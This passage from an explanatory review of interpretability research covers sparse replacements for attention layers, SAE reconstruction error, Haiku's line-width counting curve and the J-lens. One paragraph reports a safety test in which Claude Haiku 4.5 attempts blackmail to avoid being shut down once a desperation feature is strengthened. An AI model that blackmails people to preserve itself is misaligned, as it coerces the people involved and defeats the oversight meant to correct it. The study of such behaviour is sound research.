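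A mechanism may also be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into parts that can span more than one head, and finds that the interpretable parts usually do. One example is attention to the previous token, which researchers have long attributed to individual heads.

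## Replacing attention layers with sparse parts in Qwen3-1.7B

Researchers who study attention heads one at a time may never find a mechanism that spans several heads. Transcoders address a similar problem in MLP layers by replacing polysemantic neurons with sparse features, and several groups have tried to do the same for attention. In the most ambitious attempt, a team at Fudan University built sparse replacements for both the attention and MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

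### Attention superposition

The argument for attention superposition is an analogy with superposition in MLP layers. A model may need more attentional behaviours than it has heads. If it uses only a few of these behaviours at a time, it could implement them all by using a different combination of heads for each.

Suppose a behaviour should use information only from names. Head 1 splits its attention evenly between a name and a verb, and writes the direction $u$ for both. Head 2 splits its attention evenly between the same verb and the first token of the text, and writes $-u$ for the verb and nothing for the first token. The heads' outputs sum to $0.5u + 0.5u - 0.5u = 0.5u$. The verb's contributions cancel, leaving only the name's, although neither head attends only to names.

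He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite a toy case that Anthropic constructed in 2024, in which two heads carry five attentional behaviours. This shows that attention superposition is possible, but not that language models use it. They add three observations about real models:

- Some heads do several unrelated things. "Successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy tokens and help form acronyms.
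- An earlier survey failed to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads.
- SAE features trained on attention outputs often get contributions from several heads.

The first two are weak evidence, because a head can be polysemantic without superposition and can be hard to interpret just because it has a high rank. The third shows that several heads contribute to a feature, but each head might visibly do the same thing on its own, as several induction heads do.

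In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would count a behaviour as an example if it were hard to see in any single head but clear from a few heads together. The heads that help Haiku track line width don't qualify, because each makes sense alone. They also doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads. The project history of *Llamascopium*, a software library from Fudan's OpenMOSS team, lists an example "in the wild" from 2024, but that was in Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on a board game.

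### Early designs

The designs in the table all describe an attention layer using many simple parts, only a few of which should be active at once. They differ in what they learn to predict and where their attention patterns come from.

| Design | Learns to predict | Attention patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE | The layer's output, from that same output | Leaves them to the original heads |
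| Attention Replacement Layer | The layer's output, from its input | Learns new ones |
| Multi-token transcoder | The layer's output or the residual stream after it, from the layer's input | Mixes those of the original heads |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | The layer's output, from its input | Learns new ones, which groups of parts share |

An attention-output SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on what an attention layer adds to the residual stream. That output is a sum over heads and source positions, so researchers can split a feature's input the same way to see which heads and tokens activated it. For a feature that responds to phrases about replacement or substitution, Neuronpedia lists a weight for each of 12 heads. The three largest are 0.26, 0.19 and 0.12.

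In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results from several attempts at Anthropic to decompose attention layers. They added attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs that already used a cross-layer transcoder. The graphs then showed the layer and position at which attention moved information, but they helped less than the researchers had expected. The added features often resembled features that were already in the graph or that a reader could have guessed. An attention-output SAE also can't explain why a head attends where it does, because it decomposes only the attention layer's output.

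The Attention Replacement Layer was more ambitious. Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and penalized complicated heads. They found that a penalty of the form

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{*}\;\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_{*}\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

has the right properties in theory. The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_{*}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so it tends to grow with the rank.

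A calculation shows why $\beta$ has to lie in that range. Take $\beta = 3/4$ and let every singular value be 1. Two unrelated rules, such as "keep … in mind" and a similar rule for another phrase, have a penalty of $(2\times2)^{3/4} \approx 2.8$ in one head but only $1 + 1 = 2$ in two heads, so separating them lowers the penalty. An induction head that matches along 64 directions and copies along 64 has a penalty of $(64\times64)^{3/4} = 512$. If its copying were divided among 64 heads, each would have to repeat the whole match, which would raise the total penalty to $64\times64^{3/4} \approx 1{,}448$. The unrelated rules would stay together if $\beta$ were below 1/2, and the induction head would break up if $\beta$ were above 1.

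In practice, the researchers found some heads that implemented single rules and some that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. They think this was most likely because they had not optimized the training well. Scaling to large numbers of heads was hard, there were many settings to choose, and they had no clear measure for comparing results. They set the approach aside, although they think it could probably work.

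Multi-token transcoders avoid much of this difficulty by borrowing the original heads' attention patterns. Each feature $k$ has an activation $f_k(x_j)$ at every source position, a direction $d_k$ that it writes at the destination, and a list of weights $\lambda_{kh}$ that say how much it uses each head $h$. The predicted output at position $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j\le i}\Big(\lambda_{k0}\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h \lambda_{kh}\, a^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j),$$

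where $a^h_{ij}$ is the original attention weight and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The $\delta$ term lets a feature act on a token without moving anything, as an MLP feature does. The weights can be negative, so a feature can subtract one head's pattern from another's, as in the example with the name and the verb.

Jermyn and colleagues trained a version with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had almost the same head weights.

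To test for attention superposition, the researchers restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition, but it is indirect, because restricting a flexible approximation usually makes it worse whether or not the original model has superposition.

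They also found signs that behaviours span layers. An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. However, they picked these layers for having the clearest induction heads, so other pairs may overlap less.

A multi-token transcoder can't explain attention patterns that it takes from the original heads. Jermyn and colleagues therefore tried to rebuild the patterns from pairs of features, where each query feature interacts with only one key feature. They struggled to get the error below 25% without activating too many features when each pair compared just one direction on each side. About 1,000 induction features produced nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. Some were specific and easy to interpret, such as one for surnames. The researchers suspected that a reasonable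 number of one-dimensional comparisons may not be enough to reproduce attention.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Lorsa, the design by He and colleagues, learns its own attention patterns, like the Attention Replacement Layer. Each of its parts, called a unit here, has query and key matrices like an ordinary head but only a single vector $w_v$ for reading and a single vector $w_o$ for writing. Its activation at position $i$, and the layer's predicted output, are

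$$z_i^h = \sum_{j\le i} a^h_{ij}\,(w_v^h\cdot x_j), \qquad \hat y_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\, w_o^h .$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest activations at a position contribute to the output. Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and the real layer's output. He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of two models.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
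| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

There are far fewer QK circuits than units because the units share them. He et al. wanted one-dimensional QK circuits too, but performance dropped sharply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Full-sized query and key matrices for each of thousands of units would take a lot of compute, so 64 units share one pair in Pythia-160M and 128 share one in Llama. Performance also dropped sharply when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads.

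The researchers describe a group of Lorsa units with the same QK circuit as "almost identical to an original MHSA head" (MHSA is ordinary multi-head attention), except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. To test whether Lorsa merely reuses the original attention patterns, they fixed its QK circuits to those of the original heads. This left 12.4% of the output's variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its own QK circuits from a random start. Most of the fit is therefore available from the original patterns, with the outputs divided into sparse directions, and learning new patterns improves it only slightly.

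That small gain seems at odds with the large penalty Jermyn and colleagues saw when they restricted features to one head, but the two studies used different models and measures. Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active features at a fixed error, while He and colleagues compared the error at a fixed number of active units. A large change in the number of active features can correspond to a small change in error.

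### What Lorsa units do

He et al. used GPT-4o to score how interpretable the units are. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from eight of its strongest examples, then used it to predict the unit's behaviour on four other strong examples and four random texts. The researchers compared 100 Lorsa units with 100 attention-output SAE features in each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, once for activations and once for the source tokens behind them. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both methods scored worse in deeper layers.

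Lorsa is therefore about as interpretable as an SAE, while also giving each unit a single attention pattern. For example, on "36+62=", six units in Llama 3.1 8B move information about the two numbers to the equals sign. For 36, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. For 62, the units respond to numbers ending in 2, numbers from 38 to 63, and numbers from 55 to 99, and only 62 fits all three. What a unit responds to also depends on the operation. One unit responds to second numbers ending in 4 in addition, but to 4, 24 or 40 in multiplication.

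To see how the units relate to the original heads, He and colleagues counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of each unit's output. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units come mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. (The main text of the paper puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%, which fits only the units that need three or more.)

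This is the most direct measurement of spread in a language model, but it doesn't settle whether attention superposition occurs. For example, one unit performs induction for the word "you" and gets about equal contributions from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so studying either one could have revealed the behaviour. A confirmed example of attention superposition would need a unit whose behaviour isn't visible in any of its heads individually.

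### Lorsa's errors

Lorsa generally has a larger error than an attention-output SAE on the same layer. He et al. expected this, because an SAE starts from the output it has to rebuild, while Lorsa has to compute that output from the layer's input.

The two methods' errors also rise and fall together across layers and tokens, and tend to point in similar directions. Unrelated faults would not produce this pattern. He et al. suggest that both methods miss something in the model's activations that a sparse sum of directions captures badly, perhaps very rare features, or parts that are non-linear or almost always active. If so, adding units may not remove the error, and comparing the two methods won't reveal what they both miss.

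Most of the units were also inactive, as were most of the features in attention-output SAEs. OpenMOSS later traced such dead features to the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which mostly stay within a small subspace of the residual stream, and proposed starting the training inside that subspace.

He and colleagues had less success with composition. Since Lorsa splits heads into finer parts, they hoped to find more pairs like the previous-token head and the induction head. Their early attempts to find Q- or K-composition between Lorsa units failed. They did recover the standard induction circuit from a two-layer model after replacing its attention layers with Lorsa and its MLP layers with transcoders. But that circuit was already well understood, and they found no interesting graphs involving transcoder features because the model was too limited.

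### The Qwen3-1.7B replacement model

In February 2026, OpenMOSS applied the same combination to larger models in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. A Complete Replacement Model replaces the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa, whereas *Circuit Tracing* had replaced only the MLP layers. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. The Lorsa set for one middle layer, listed on Neuronpedia as *15-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, has about 16,000 units, with 64 active per token.

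In a graph built only from transcoders, an edge between two words adds up every route through every attention head. The new graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa units, drawn as triangles next to the transcoders' circles, so a path between words can pass through a particular attention unit in a particular layer. For each unit, a reader can see how much each source token contributed to its activation. This is more informative than the attention pattern alone because the contribution also depends on the token's value, $w_v\cdot x_j$. For example, a token with 70% of the attention and a value of 0.1 would contribute 0.07, while a token with 20% of the attention and a value of 3 would contribute 0.6.

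The graphs also offer what Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls QK tracing. This splits a unit's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key, much as Kamath and colleagues did for Haiku's heads. Each unit's page lists the pairs with the largest contributions and the features with the largest marginal contributions. A feature's marginal contribution is the sum of the contributions from every pair that includes it. In the invented table for "Aunt Mary Sue", the query feature "Mary" contributed 2.9 through one pair and 0.1 through the other, so its marginal contribution is 3.0. A feature that contributes a little through each of many pairs can rank high on the marginal list without appearing on the list of pairs.

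However, QK tracing on a Lorsa unit explains the substitute's attention, and the original heads may attend for other reasons. In the 2025 design, units that share a QK circuit also have identical attention patterns. QK tracing can therefore show why the group attends to a token, but not why one of its units is active and another isn't, which depends on what each unit reads from that token.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the release with the graph for a well-known prompt in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer "Austin", a model needs to connect Dallas with Texas and bring the result to the end of the prompt. The graph now includes attention units as well as transcoder features, so readers can look up which units carry information from "Dallas" and which pairs of features made them attend there. The announcement doesn't trace these steps or report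 any intervention on the original model to check them, so the example demonstrates a new kind of graph but doesn't yet give a new explanation of the answer.

### What "complete" means

A Complete Replacement Model is called complete because it has a sparse substitute for every attention and MLP layer. The name doesn't mean that the substitutes reproduce those layers exactly, or that people understand all the units. Wherever a substitute's output differs from the original layer's, an attribution graph still needs an error node to match the original model.

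The release pages give no figure for how much error remains in Qwen3-1.7B. The closest published figures are for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, in which Lorsa left 11% to 12% of variance unexplained. Those figures cover only attention and don't show how far errors build up from one layer to the next.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measure both reconstruction, which is how closely a substitute's output matches that of the layer it replaces, and replacement, which is how closely the whole substituted model matches the original. They measure replacement by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions or by how often both rank the same next token first. They argue that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own, and that changing something in it should have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the original. A Complete Replacement Model makes it possible to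 test whether changes have the same effect for attention as well as for MLP layers, because its design doesn't require any part to stay frozen. Passing this test would show a much stronger kind of completeness than having a substitute for every layer.

### Parts that write in one direction

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all assume that each part writes in a single direction. Luger and colleagues explain why this is attractive. A polysemantic head writes different behaviours in different directions, and a behaviour spread over several heads still adds up to one direction in their combined output. Parts with one direction each can therefore in principle separate the behaviours in both cases. Such parts are also convenient to study, because a single number measures how active each one is.

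The assumption works badly for copying. $n$ parts with one output direction each can only write within an $n$-dimensional space, whatever they attend to. A copying head whose OV circuit has rank 64 can write in 64 independent directions, so an exact substitute needs at least 64 parts. An approximate one could need fewer if the head hardly uses some of its directions, as the low-rank structure of attention outputs suggests. Lorsa has more than enough parts, with about eight for each of the 768 output dimensions that Pythia-160M's 12 heads have per layer.

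The drawback is that one rule is split into a long list of narrower ones. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues labelled separate Lorsa induction units for "you", "ve", last names, abbreviations, words after "and" or "with", and Italian text. Each label may be accurate, but the rule "copy whatever followed this token last time" covers all of these cases and also predicts what happens with tokens that aren't on the list. Luger and colleagues raise the same objection about succession, where "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2" may belong to one behaviour.

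Sharing a QK circuit isn't enough to make Lorsa units one behaviour. He and colleagues found groups with a shared circuit whose units had no clear connection in meaning. Such groups are natural candidates for recovering the rule by recombining units, since together their units have almost the form of an ordinary head.

Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features of their multi-token transcoders by which heads they use. The group sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, and did so again when they analyzed two layers at once. They had expected many small groups for simple rules and a few large ones for copying. If this result reflects the model and not the method, there is no single right number of output directions, and a fixed rank of 64 would suit attention no better than a rank of one. They suggest training transcoders whose features vary in rank, which is close to what the Attention Replacement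 Layer was meant to learn.

Luger and colleagues propose trying the existing designs on a few early-layer heads that researchers already understand. They suspect that a good decomposition would split Haiku's line-width head into three parts but keep the answer-selection head as a single part of high rank. The designs that write in one direction could not keep the answer-selection head as a single part.

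## What the residual stream holds

SAEs assume that the residual stream is the sum of a few active parts, each with one direction, just as Lorsa assumes for attention. This sum always leaves some error. Some of what it captures, such as a running count, is easier to understand as a curve than as a list of directions. Knowing what the stream contains also doesn't show which of it the model uses.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

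For an activation $x$, the error is $x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)$. Researchers usually report its size as the fraction of the variance in $x$ that the SAE leaves unexplained. Larger SAEs leave less unexplained, but Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error follows a power law plus a constant, so some error would remain however large the SAE became.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how predictable this error is. They took openly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation itself. This splits the error into two parts:

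$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = Bx + n(x).$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and $n(x)$ the nonlinear error. On activations they had not used for fitting, the linear error accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. If an SAE leaves 20% of the variance in $x$ unexplained and half of that is linear, the nonlinear error amounts to 10% of the original variance. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with a linear function of the activation usually explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

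The linear error probably consists partly of features that the SAE has not learned. Suppose the model has a direction for chemical elements but the SAE has no feature for it. The reconstruction then lacks that direction whenever a text mentions an element, and a matrix that projects $x$ onto the direction can predict what is missing. Larger SAEs learn more features, and Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers the linear error shrank as SAEs grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same as long as the number of active features did. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did.

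If the nonlinear error contains few unlearned features, it should be harder for a new SAE to decompose than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences fit the prediction, but they are too small to show that the two parts are entirely different in kind.

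Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction discards the error, which is the part of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, and makes the model's predictions worse. When Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore contributes to the model's predictions.

Whether the reconstruction error is unusually damaging for its size depends on what it is compared with. Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its reconstruction hurt predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, found that this gap disappeared when they instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. A plausible reason is that later layers respond more to directions in which activations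 normally vary than to arbitrary ones, and that the error lies largely along those normal directions.

Engels and colleagues also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best combination of the same number of features. This cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the preceding layer's components predicted up to about 10% of the total error. The researchers suggest giving SAEs an extra channel for content that is always present and so doesn't fit a sparse description.

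Work since 2025 has shown more about the error's effects than about what it contains. In attribution graphs, the error hid the origin of one of Haiku's refusals, and it may also have hidden the explicit calculations that Kamath and colleagues failed to find. Neither study identified what the error encodes. If an SAE doesn't find a representation, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

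### The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some content is hard to understand from its features even when the features reconstruct it well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails or court rulings. Its input tokens don't include their length in characters. Haiku has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and work out whether the next word will fit. In one prompt, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word would be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so Haiku predicts a line break.

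The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line at every width. Ten features in a sparse dictionary of 10 million tracked the number of characters since the last line break. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and two of the features were active at once for most counts.

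The features overlap because they approximate a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150, giving one point per count. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these points, and in those dimensions the points formed a twisting curve, somewhat like a helix. The model's estimate of the count corresponds to a position along the curve. The ten features mark ten places on it, and mixing neighbouring features approximates the places in between well.

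A linear probe, a simpler test that looks for a single direction that predicts the count, reached an $R^2$ of 0.985 after the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero). This result shows that the count can be read along one direction, but not whether the model represents it along a straight line or how the model uses it.

A curve in six dimensions keeps the vectors for different counts at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. On a straight line, neighbours would need a large enough gap to be told apart, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, and normalization would then squeeze the long vectors together. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this, but it would take 150 dimensions. The curve does cause some interference, because the vector for one count points partly against the vectors for counts a moderate distance away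 and partly along those for counts further off.

Curved representations also appear outside counting. The addition networks arrange numbers in circles, and Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence of circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Other researchers have found similar curves for colours ordered by hue, for dates of the year and for years of the twentieth century.

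### How several heads build the count

Haiku computes the count mainly with attention heads in its first two layers. The token embeddings encode how long each token is, and the heads combine this with how far the current token is from the last line break.

A hypothetical head with limits of 5 and 10 tokens attends to the previous line break for the first 5 tokens of a line, then starts to spread its attention over up to 10 recent tokens. A token averages about four characters, so while the head attends to the line break, its OV circuit pushes the estimate towards 5 × 4 = 20 characters. Once the head no longer attends to the line break at all, the current token must be at least 15 tokens into the line, and the head pushes the estimate towards 15 × 4 = 60 characters. It also corrects the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

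Such a head gives only a rough estimate, but the heads have different limits. In the first layer, each head writes almost along a single direction within the space of the count, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve. Five important heads in that layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

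A list of each head's role would therefore miss the curve, which exists only in the sum of the heads' outputs. The same is true of the heads that compare the count with the line width.

### How heads compare the count with the line width

At each line break, the residual stream holds the length of the line that just ended, and these lengths lie on their own curve. Gurnee and colleagues describe a "boundary head" that forms its query from the current count and its key from the line length at an earlier line break. Its QK circuit rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line length. With an offset of 5, for example, a count of 45 would best match a length of 50. The head then attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

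This comparison needs more than one dimension. If the count and the line width were each a number along a single direction, the attention score would be proportional to their product. A count of 40 with a width of 50 would then get the same score as a count of 20 with a width of 100, although the first line has 10 characters left and the second has 80.

One boundary head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters either, since head 0 produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs vary most over other parts of the range. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of all three is a curve in two dimensions on which each number of remaining characters has its own position.

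Near its final layers, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the likely next word in roughly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, 91% of the time it ranked a randomly chosen case where a line break was correct above one where it wasn't. Some of the errors come from the boundary's simplicity and some from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

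### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by removing the count's subspace from an early layer. This had a large effect on predictions only when the next token was a line break. Removing a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share it. The researchers consider this less of a risk here because the count is active on nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features.

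They then changed the count directly. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c .$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers and for the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. A similar change to the number of remaining characters also shifted the prediction.

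In a more demanding test, the researchers used the explanation to predict a mistake. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. The researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. This divided the heads' attention between the line break and "@@", and disrupted Haiku's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried lowered the probability of a line break only moderately. The few that lowered it substantially were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more.

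Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one line width, how it deals with uncertainty about the count, or what it does when the next word consists of several tokens. They also relied on features alone to describe how the model chooses the next word.

### What a list of features leaves scattered

A list of features can describe the counting mechanism correctly but make it hard to understand. Suppose there are ten features for the count and ten for the line width. Describing how one boundary head compares them then takes 100 weights, one for each pair of features, and describing three heads takes 300. If the count and the line width are described as curves instead, each head aligns the two at a certain offset. This description is shorter and covers the values between the features. The researchers also used it to correctly predict that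 they would find more boundary heads after the first.

Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of working with separate features a "complexity tax". Several features can also represent the same range of a quantity. In the study, three features responded to the same range of roughly 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, one mainly at large widths, and one mainly near the end of the line.

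However, the researchers could not have started with the curve. They first tried probing and patching without any features, and made little progress because they trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. From the features, they learned that the model represents these separately. They could then draw the curve because they could list every count in advance and average the activations for each. Most concepts have no such list, and the researchers had no automatic method for finding curves.

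Even with the right features, ordinary labels were of little help. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not tell how they differed by reading the texts that activated them. They found the differences by testing the features on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports that openly available models also have features tuned to particular positions, and that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

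### Which features change behaviour

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a network may not use a feature even if the feature is easy to describe in words. It also cites work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score can therefore be weak evidence that the model uses the features in its own computation.

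In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a feature's connections to later features reveal more about its effect than the texts that activate it do. In response to "What is the color of grass?", two features in the middle layers were active on the word "green". Both promoted tokens related to green and activated on similar texts about the colour in computer code. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

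The two features had different downstream connections, which the researchers ranked by TWERA, the measure from *Circuit Tracing* that weights a connection by how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active. The feature that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as 00FF00 for green. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the prompt asks for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer became 0000FF, the code for blue.

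They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to have this effect. The score is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
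|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using activating texts alone was barely better than guessing. Adding downstream features helped more than adding promoted tokens, but the best score was closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking, and ten groups are a small sample. The improvement may be modest partly because TWERA ignores attention.

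The method was useful in one safety test with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant learns that someone intends to shut it down, and it has compromising information about that person. The model normally refuses to blackmail them. Of several features related to desperation, only one had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening that feature led the model to attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

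### Content that the model can put into words

Instead of starting from features, one can look for the content that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, does this with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The researchers make a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position, and calculate how it would affect the final layer at that position and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to separate what the model tends to do with a direction in general from what it does with it in one context:

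$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{\ell}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If the residual stream points strongly along the vector for "spider", the model is disposed to produce that word, either now or later. The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words for any activation. The older logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to the middle layers, which assumes that directions keep the same meaning throughout the model. This works reasonably well in late layers but less well in early ones.

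There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so enough of them could describe any activation. The J-space is therefore defined as the activations that a small number of these vectors can build, usually no more than 25. In a typical activation from the middle layers, about 25 vectors were active above chance level. They accounted for at most 10% of its variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, so the great majority of what the residual stream holds is outside the J-space.

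### What the J-space is used for

The J-space accounts for a small share of the variance but has a large effect on some tasks. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify the animal first. The word "spider" appears in the J-lens results, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" component for an "ant" component, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, changed the answer from 8 to 6.

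Because a J-lens vector is defined by its effect on output, swapping one for another is expected to have some effect. The researchers therefore also built representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and tested swaps of each part on two kinds of task. In the first, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. A swap succeeded if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. In the second, the model answered questions that required an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, and the swap had to change the most likely answer.

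| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping only the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping only the remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder worked partly by bringing the new concept into the J-space at a later layer. Holding the relevant parts of the J-space at their normal values reduced the remainder's success rate from 5% to zero on the first task and from 28% to 6% on the second.

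The weights suggest that such a small part of the stream can matter so much because later layers respond strongly to it, which its share of the variance doesn't measure. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplifies a typical J-lens vector about ten times as strongly as a random direction, and some attention heads specialize in copying these vectors between positions.

A model can use a character count to break lines without having it in the J-space, and can bring the count in when a question requires it. The researchers gave a model passages with fixed line widths and asked it to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of the length written as a word. When the model only had to continue the text, numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-lens results, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When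 it had to give the length, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed an answer from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S.

Large parts of the model's ability don't depend on the J-space. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. Classifying sentiment and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected, and at most positions in ordinary text, the most likely next token changed far less often than the two-step answers did. A complete account of the J-space would therefore explain some kinds of reasoning but not much of how the model processes text.

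### When a J-lens reading misleads

A word can appear in the J-lens results without the model using it. In an experiment with a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the passage's language and offer Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the J-lens results at similar rates in all these cases.

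The words can also overstate how many separate thoughts there are. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, its top words included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". These probably aren't thoughts about different objects, because the researchers think such groups of words represent a shared category.

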